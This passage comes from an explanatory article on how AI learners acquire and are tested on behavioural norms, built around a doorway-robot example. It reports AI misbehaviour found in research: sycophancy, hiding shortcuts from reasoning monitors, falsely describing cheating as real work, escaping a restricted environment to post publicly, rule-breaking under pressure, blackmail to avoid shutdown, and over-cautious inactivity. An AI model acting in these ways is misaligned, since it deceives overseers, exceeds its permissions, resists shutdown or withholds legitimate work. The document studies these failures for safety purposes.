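OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but users would be expected to like a model that flatters them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the numbers looked good.

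Several things changed at once, so readers can't tell from the account how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI also saw that memory of the user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The later experiments with user profiles make it more plausible that memory contributed.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Punishing bad behaviour can also train a learner to conceal it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals that the model is taking a shortcut, such as satisfying a test without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the detailed figures,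 and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes them:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number left out of the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, though somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

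In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run. It is weaker evidence about the use of shortcuts, which might have increased anyway. The run was small and not part of any production model.

The manager could make the same mistake with the robot's log. Suppose the manager learns about unwatched shoves only from the log and deducts 5 for each one reported. The robot then earns 5 for shoving and reporting it, 6 for waiting, and 10 for shoving without reporting it, so the deduction teaches it to leave shoves out of the log.

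### What reduces the problem

**Giving the teacher more information** deals most directly with hidden behaviour. The manager can store recordings from every door and review a random sample that the robot cannot predict. As with missed violations, the penalty must grow as the share reviewed shrinks, so reviewing a tenth of the recordings requires a penalty above 40. A separate permissibility filter needs no such penalty, because it can learn from the reviewed clips that the norm also applies when nobody is watching. Reviewing encounters that the manager already watched would add nothing.

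When full recordings aren't available, the designer can tell the learner what the teacher was able to see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated teachers in four small cases about installing software. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four. Accounting for the teacher's limited view produced the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

The doorway shows why this correction can fail. If the manager gives fast deliveries a score of 8 and suspects a shove in 20% of them, the learner knows only that

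0.8 × (value of an empty doorway) + 0.2 × (value of a shove) = 8

Values of 10 and 0 fit this equation, but so do 5 and 20, which would make shoving the best action. More scores of the same kind can't show which pair is right. Scoring a few fully visible trips through an empty doorway would establish that those trips are worth 10, which leaves 0 for the shove. The designer also has to know what the manager suspects. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the designer's estimate of this cause only small errors in the result, provided the feedback leaves no such ambiguity.

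**Judging after the consequences are known** should help when the good impression doesn't last. A traveller who rates the booking at the airport won't reward a false confirmation. OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the GPT-4o update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That supports later ratings, but it doesn't measure how much they would help. At the office, the manager could rate each day's deliveries the next morning, after colleagues have had time to complain. Each rating must still refer to a particular clip, or the delay will make it unclear which action earned it. The ratings also can't account for harm that nobody reports.

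**Not penalising candid reports** lets the teacher keep learning about behaviour they would otherwise miss. Google doesn't penalise the model's written reasoning for this reason. The manager could likewise deduct points only for shoves found in random reviews, whatever the log contains, and use the log to fix causes, such as an impossible delivery schedule. If reported shoves led to more reviews of the same robot, it would again have an incentive to omit them. Under this policy, the manager has to leave some known violations unpunished. The policy also doesn't reward accurate reports, so the manager still has to compare the log with the recordings.

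**Limiting optimisation** means stopping training early or charging the learner for moving away from its starting policy. With r as the reward, D as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy and κ as the strength of the charge, the learner maximises

r − κ × D

For a single choice between two actions, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of an action by e^(gain/κ), where the gain is how much more reward that action earns than the other. Suppose the robot starts by pushing in 1% of unwatched encounters. Pushing gains 4 points over waiting, so the robot ends up pushing 36% of the time with κ = 1, but only 3% with κ = 4. A larger κ also limits useful learning. If the robot starts by pushing in 90% of watched encounters, where waiting gains 1 point, κ = 4 raises the probability of waiting only from 10% to 12%. The penalty for departing from the starting policy is most useful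 when that policy already behaves well.

Experiments on limiting optimisation have had mixed results. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the written reasoning to the reward could produce more capable and better-behaved agents when optimisation was light. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while full reinforcement learning increased two. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, so stopping early would have left little room for useful learning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy still learned to cheat, while their written reasoning falsely described solving the problem.

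Williams and colleagues also had mixed results from filtering the training data. When they removed conversations that an AI judge considered harmful, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which would have made the problem harder to notice.

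**Isolating what the model learns from shortcuts** is a newer approach. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that recent leading models still take shortcuts of this kind, according to their documentation, and that penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. In their method, when a monitor flags a shortcut, training changes only a designated set of parameters, which the designer removes afterwards. This prevented shortcuts, including ones the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tested it only on small models with simple monitors. The method also needs a monitor that catches at least some violations, so at the office the manager would still have to review recordings from the unwatched doors.

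## Testing whether the norm has been learned

Recordings from the office doors show how the robot behaves there now. They don't show what it will do at an unfamiliar door, with people it has never met, or when a parcel is unusually urgent. The manager has to test those cases deliberately:

1. Write down what counts as a violation, and have somebody other than the teacher do the scoring.
2. Stop the robot from learning, so that it can't pick up the norm during the test.
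3. Record violations and task success separately, and compare task success with the best score that permissible actions could achieve.
4. Test in new places, with new teammates, without feedback and with higher stakes, and count violations separately for each condition.
5. Include cases where a robot that has learned the norm would act differently from one that has learned a habit or an accidental cue.
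6. Return to teaching if a result misses a limit set beforehand, then test again with new cases.

### Two scores and a fair ceiling

Suppose a test has 100 encounters at doors. In 60 of them the robot can wait, which has an effectiveness of 6. In the other 40 a trolley is close behind, so the best permissible action is the detour, which has an effectiveness of 3. The robot can therefore achieve a total effectiveness of at most 60 × 6 + 40 × 3 = 480 through permissible actions.

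| Robot's behaviour | Effectiveness | Share of permissible best | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the detour | 300 | 63% | 0 |
| Waits if it can, otherwise pushes past | 760 | 158% | 40 |
| Waits if it can, otherwise takes the detour | 480 | 100% | 0 |

If the manager counted only violations, the first robot would look as good as the third. The second would look best if the manager measured only effectiveness, although no robot could score above 480 without breaking the norm. The Tetris experiment with STAR used a similar ceiling.

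Separate averages for task completion and norm compliance don't show how often a robot does both. If it completes 80% of its deliveries and keeps the norm on 80% of its trips, it may do both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of trips. This is why Li and colleagues counted completed, violation-free trials in NormGym. They built every trial so that the shortest route broke the norm, because otherwise a model could pass by taking the shortest route. Tests with two reference planners confirmed the design. The one given the norm succeeded in every trial, and the one without it finished every task but always broke the norm.

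Vishwanath and colleagues found in their review that few research teams shared a test setting, and that most compared their ethical learner with one not designed to act ethically. This comparison can show that the teaching had some effect, but not how far the learner is from the best permissible behaviour.

### How many clean trials are enough

If the robot breaks the norm with probability p at each encounter, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent encounters is

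(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. For 300 encounters,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.99%

If 300 encounters pass without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 40 encounters a day, a 1% rate would mean an average of two shoves in a five-day week. The upper limit after n encounters without a violation is roughly 3/n, so the manager needs about 3,000 such encounters to show a rate below 0.1%. One violation in 300 encounters raises the limit to about 1.6%.

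The calculation can easily make a robot look safer than it is:

- **Too few opportunities.** If only 30 of 300 trips involve a person in a doorway, the test has 30 trials and the limit is 9.5%.
- **Repeated cases.** If the test uses ten colleagues 30 times each, and the robot always treats the same colleague the same way, it has only ten independent trials. The limit is then 26%.
- **Missed violations.** If the scorer notices only half the shoves, the limit doubles to 2%.
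- **Pooled conditions.** If the manager divides 300 encounters equally among six conditions, each has 50 trials and a limit of 5.8%.

### Choosing the conditions

More feedback at the same door can't always settle what the robot has learned. Suppose the floor there is tiled wherever the robot could push past people and carpeted along the detour. Praise for the detour then fits both a norm against shoving and a preference for carpet. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave this kind of ambiguity. They also taught simulated learners in varied grid layouts and tested them on ten layouts not used in the teaching. The learners performed perfectly on the new grids when a program chose the layouts and questions that ruled out the most alternative goals, but did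 worse when the same number of questions was chosen at random. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, so the result supports varied teaching but doesn't show how much variety a human teacher would need.

New teammates can also change behaviour. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that language models' willingness to cooperate in moral dilemmas varied with their opponent. *Emergence World* (2026) describes long simulations of communities of language-model agents, in which Claude agents committed no violations in a community of their own kind but broke rules in 0.04% of their actions (one in 2,500) in a mixed one. The difference could be chance, and a test of 300 actions would have an 89% chance of missing violations that rare. Two agents based on Gemini models committed 216 of the mixed community's 237 explicit violations, which an average for the whole group would have hidden.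 The manager should pair the delivery robot with one robot that pushes, one that always gives way and one that stops unexpectedly, and score each robot separately.

Testing without feedback requires two trials. The manager first switches learning off to find out what the robot has learned so far, then turns learning back on, still without feedback, to find out whether the norm will last. A robot that still learns from its delivery times may gradually go back to pushing, even if it passed the first trial.

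A penalty that is large enough to stop the robot from pushing when it carries an ordinary parcel can be too small when the parcel is urgent. To test this, the manager can raise the urgency in steps and record when the robot starts to push. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training by reward and penalty can only teach a learner to weigh the penalty for breaking a norm against the gain, so the learner will break the norm whenever the gain is large enough. This argument fits a learner that adds all rewards and penalties into one total better than one that has a separate filter for permissible actions. But *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training fits the recorded cases of a norm and not the norm itself, which is a problem for filters too. A filter trained only on ordinary deliveries may misjudge an urgent one.

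### Ownership rules from a few corrections

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) tested how quickly a robot could learn which objects to leave alone. In simulation, the robot had to collect or throw away 20 coloured blocks, 15 of which belonged to three owners. The hidden rules forbade throwing away any owned block, picking up one particular owner's blocks, and collecting red blocks. After each mistake, including refusing an allowed action, the robot received automated feedback on what was allowed and, where relevant, who owned the block.

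The robot averaged 6.3 mistakes on each task. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 on the collecting task and 15 on the throwing-away task. These figures count mistakes made during learning, so they show how fast the robot learned, not how well it behaved afterwards.

A separate test checked the rules the robot had inferred. When it knew who owned each block and had been told what was allowed for every block, its rules were 99.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 94.5% with half the permissions and 78.7% with a quarter. Assuming that everything was allowed gave 58.3%. With only a quarter of the permissions, the inferred rules often had quite different meanings from the real ones, because many different rules can fit a few examples.

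In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, a real robot was throwing away a red object when a person said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left the other red objects alone because it had correctly predicted that they belonged to the same person. A robot that had merely learned to avoid red would have done the same, so the difference is hard to notice. Tan and colleagues could tell which norm their robot had learned because it stores its norms as readable rules. With a neural network, researchers would need to test it on a red object that belongs to nobody.

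The robot also refused a second person's order to throw away the first person's object. But when the second person claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot obeyed. A test of ownership norms should therefore include false claims of ownership.

### Text games with moral labels

Text games offer many more situations than a table of blocks. In 2021, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for morally good and bad actions. MACHIAVELLI, from 2023, uses interactive stories with choices. Its test set has 30 games, with labels for points, power-seeking and ethical violations, according to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025).

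MACHIAVELLI was still in use in 2026, though newer models can now help with the scoring. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for 13 kinds of violation, including deception, stealing and spying, and reported violations alongside game reward. In one game, a policy that always chose the action with the fewest violations earned an average reward of 250 without committing any. That figure is a useful reference, but another violation-free policy might have earned more, because this one ignored reward when choosing actions.

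These games can show whether a learner avoids familiar wrongs when committing them would benefit it. They are less suited to showing whether a teacher's feedback taught it a new norm. A language model has probably read many times that stealing is wrong, so Li and colleagues invented arbitrary norms. To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only copying the other agents, they also gave all of those agents an irrelevant habit that nobody enforced. They ran this check on eight norms the model had previously followed perfectly. It never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded in every trial for six of the eight.

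### Moral rewards in one dilemma, tests in others

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma and tested it on four other games. They used programmed moral rewards instead of human feedback. One version penalised the model for exploiting a partner who had cooperated, and another rewarded it based on both players' total payoff.

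The norm against exploiting a cooperator carried over to the other games. The model trained on total payoff kept cooperating even in a game where cooperating lowered the total, so it had learned a habit of cooperating instead of the principle behind its reward. Swapping the names of the actions or reversing the payoff table also changed the models' behaviour, which suggests they relied partly on how the game was presented.

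*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the moral lesson generalises. This objection weakens the evidence for the norm that carried over, but not the evidence of a habit, because a lesson that fails in a closely related game is unlikely to hold in a more distant one.

Li and colleagues set a harder test by training a small model on 33 norms and testing it on 17 others from the same families. The best training method raised the share of trials that the model completed without a violation from 0% to 13.7%. Some of that gain came from playing better in general, since task success also rose from 23.5% to 44.1%. The trained model still learned almost nothing from watching how others behaved.

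### Whether norms hold in long tasks

A learner that behaves well in a short test may still break a norm hours into a job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model was supposed to post its results only to an internal channel, but the documentation for its task asked for a public submission. The model exploited a weakness in its restricted environment to make the submission. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

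Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 open models on simulated office work that they could finish only by breaking a rule. A payment might need two signatures, for example, and have only one. In half of the comparisons, the researchers told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped. The table shows average violation rates:

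| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. Under pressure, it had appeared on their screen before 98.3% of the violations of document rules, and in 89% of a sample of violations they had written it down themselves. Watching what the learner does is therefore a better test than a quiz about the norm. Violation rates for document rules under pressure ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. To check for excessive caution, the researchers included versions of each task in which the same action was allowed. One model often did no work even in these versions, so its low violation rate was partly due to inactivity.

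Supervision during the test also affects the result. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, found that pressure to finish raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models working alone. Among the three open models, the rate under pressure was 65.3% with a simulated user who expressed trust and 41.7% with one who kept asking for reasons. If the manager questions every move during the test, the robot may look safer than it will be on its own. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) lists accumulated context as another factor in agents breaking constraints, so a long job needs a test of similar length.

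These experiments gave the models written rules, so they don't directly measure how long a norm taught by feedback lasts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using fictional dilemmas in which models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It found that feedback training based on chat had not carried over to agents using tools. Training on examples of good conduct reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included the ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used new scenarios and found four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A perfect score on a known test is therefore much stronger evidence about the behaviour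 tested than about other behaviours.

### A doorway test for norm, habit and cue

A robot can behave well during teaching for several reasons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. The manager therefore can't tell from the feedback alone what the robot has learned.

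Suppose everyone who came through the door during teaching was an employee wearing a blue lanyard, and the robot now waits every time. It may have learned the norm that people coming out go first. It may have learned a habit of stopping at doors. Or it may stop when it sees a blue lanyard, a cue that was present whenever it was punished. Four new cases separate these explanations:

| Test case | Robot with the norm | Robot with the habit | Robot with the cue |
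|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor without a lanyard comes out | Waits | Waits | Pushes past |
| The doorway is empty | Drives through | Stops | Drives through |
| The doorway is empty, but a lanyard hangs from the handle | Drives through | Stops | Stops |
| An employee comes through a gap between desks, with no door | Waits | Pushes past | Waits |

Each column has a different pattern, so no two explanations predict the same results. The test should use a slow robot, an emergency stop and volunteers who know what might happen.

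This test needs far fewer trials than measuring a rare violation, because the predictions differ so much. If a robot that relies on the cue pushes past nine visitors in ten, it will wait for five visitors in a row only once in 100,000 tests. Five trials of each case, with different people, doors and times of day, are therefore a sensible start. A mixed pattern may mean the robot has learned the norm in some places and a habit in others.

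The test can only rule out explanations that somebody thought of. For example, the robot might be responding to the sound of the hinge, which was present in every encounter at a door. Varying details that shouldn't matter, such as lighting, clothing and noise, can reveal unexpected cues. The manager should also compare watched and unwatched encounters, since the manager's presence can be a cue too.

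### When to return to teaching

The manager should set the limits before seeing any results. The office might require the upper limit for shoves to be below 1%, and effectiveness to reach at least 90% of the permissible best. Any contact with a person could send the robot back to teaching immediately, whatever the averages. The type of failure suggests what to change:

| Failure | Likely cause | Choice to revisit |
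|---|---|---|
| It shoves people even at the taught doors | Wrong or missing labels, or an update rule that doesn't suit the teacher | Check the teacher with clips whose answers are known, and check whether the teacher's standard moves |
| It behaves well only at the taught doors | Too little variety in teaching | Teach at doors with different layouts and people |
| It never breaks the norm but delivers slowly | A filter that blocks permissible actions, or too large a penalty | Review the list of blocked actions, or replace the penalty with a filter |
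| It pushes when a parcel is urgent | The norm is only a cost in the robot's total | Give permissibility its own channel, and include urgent cases |
| It behaves worse with a new teammate | Blame went to the wrong robot, or it copied the teammate | Judge each robot separately, and vary the teammates |
| It slips after feedback stops | It was working for praise, or is still learning from delivery times | Treat feedback as evidence about the norm, and keep the permissibility filter on |
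| It follows a cue | The cue always accompanied punishment | Remove that input, or teach with the cue and the violation apart |
| The scorers disagree about what counts as a violation | The office hasn't settled the norm | Agree on a written rule before teaching again |

Failed cases are useful for re-teaching, but the next test needs new cases because the robot may pass by memorising the old ones. Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A robot with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 encounters without a violation. If re-teaching changes nothing and the manager keeps testing until the robot passes, it has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The manager should therefore keep the results of every attempt and run a longer test after each failure.
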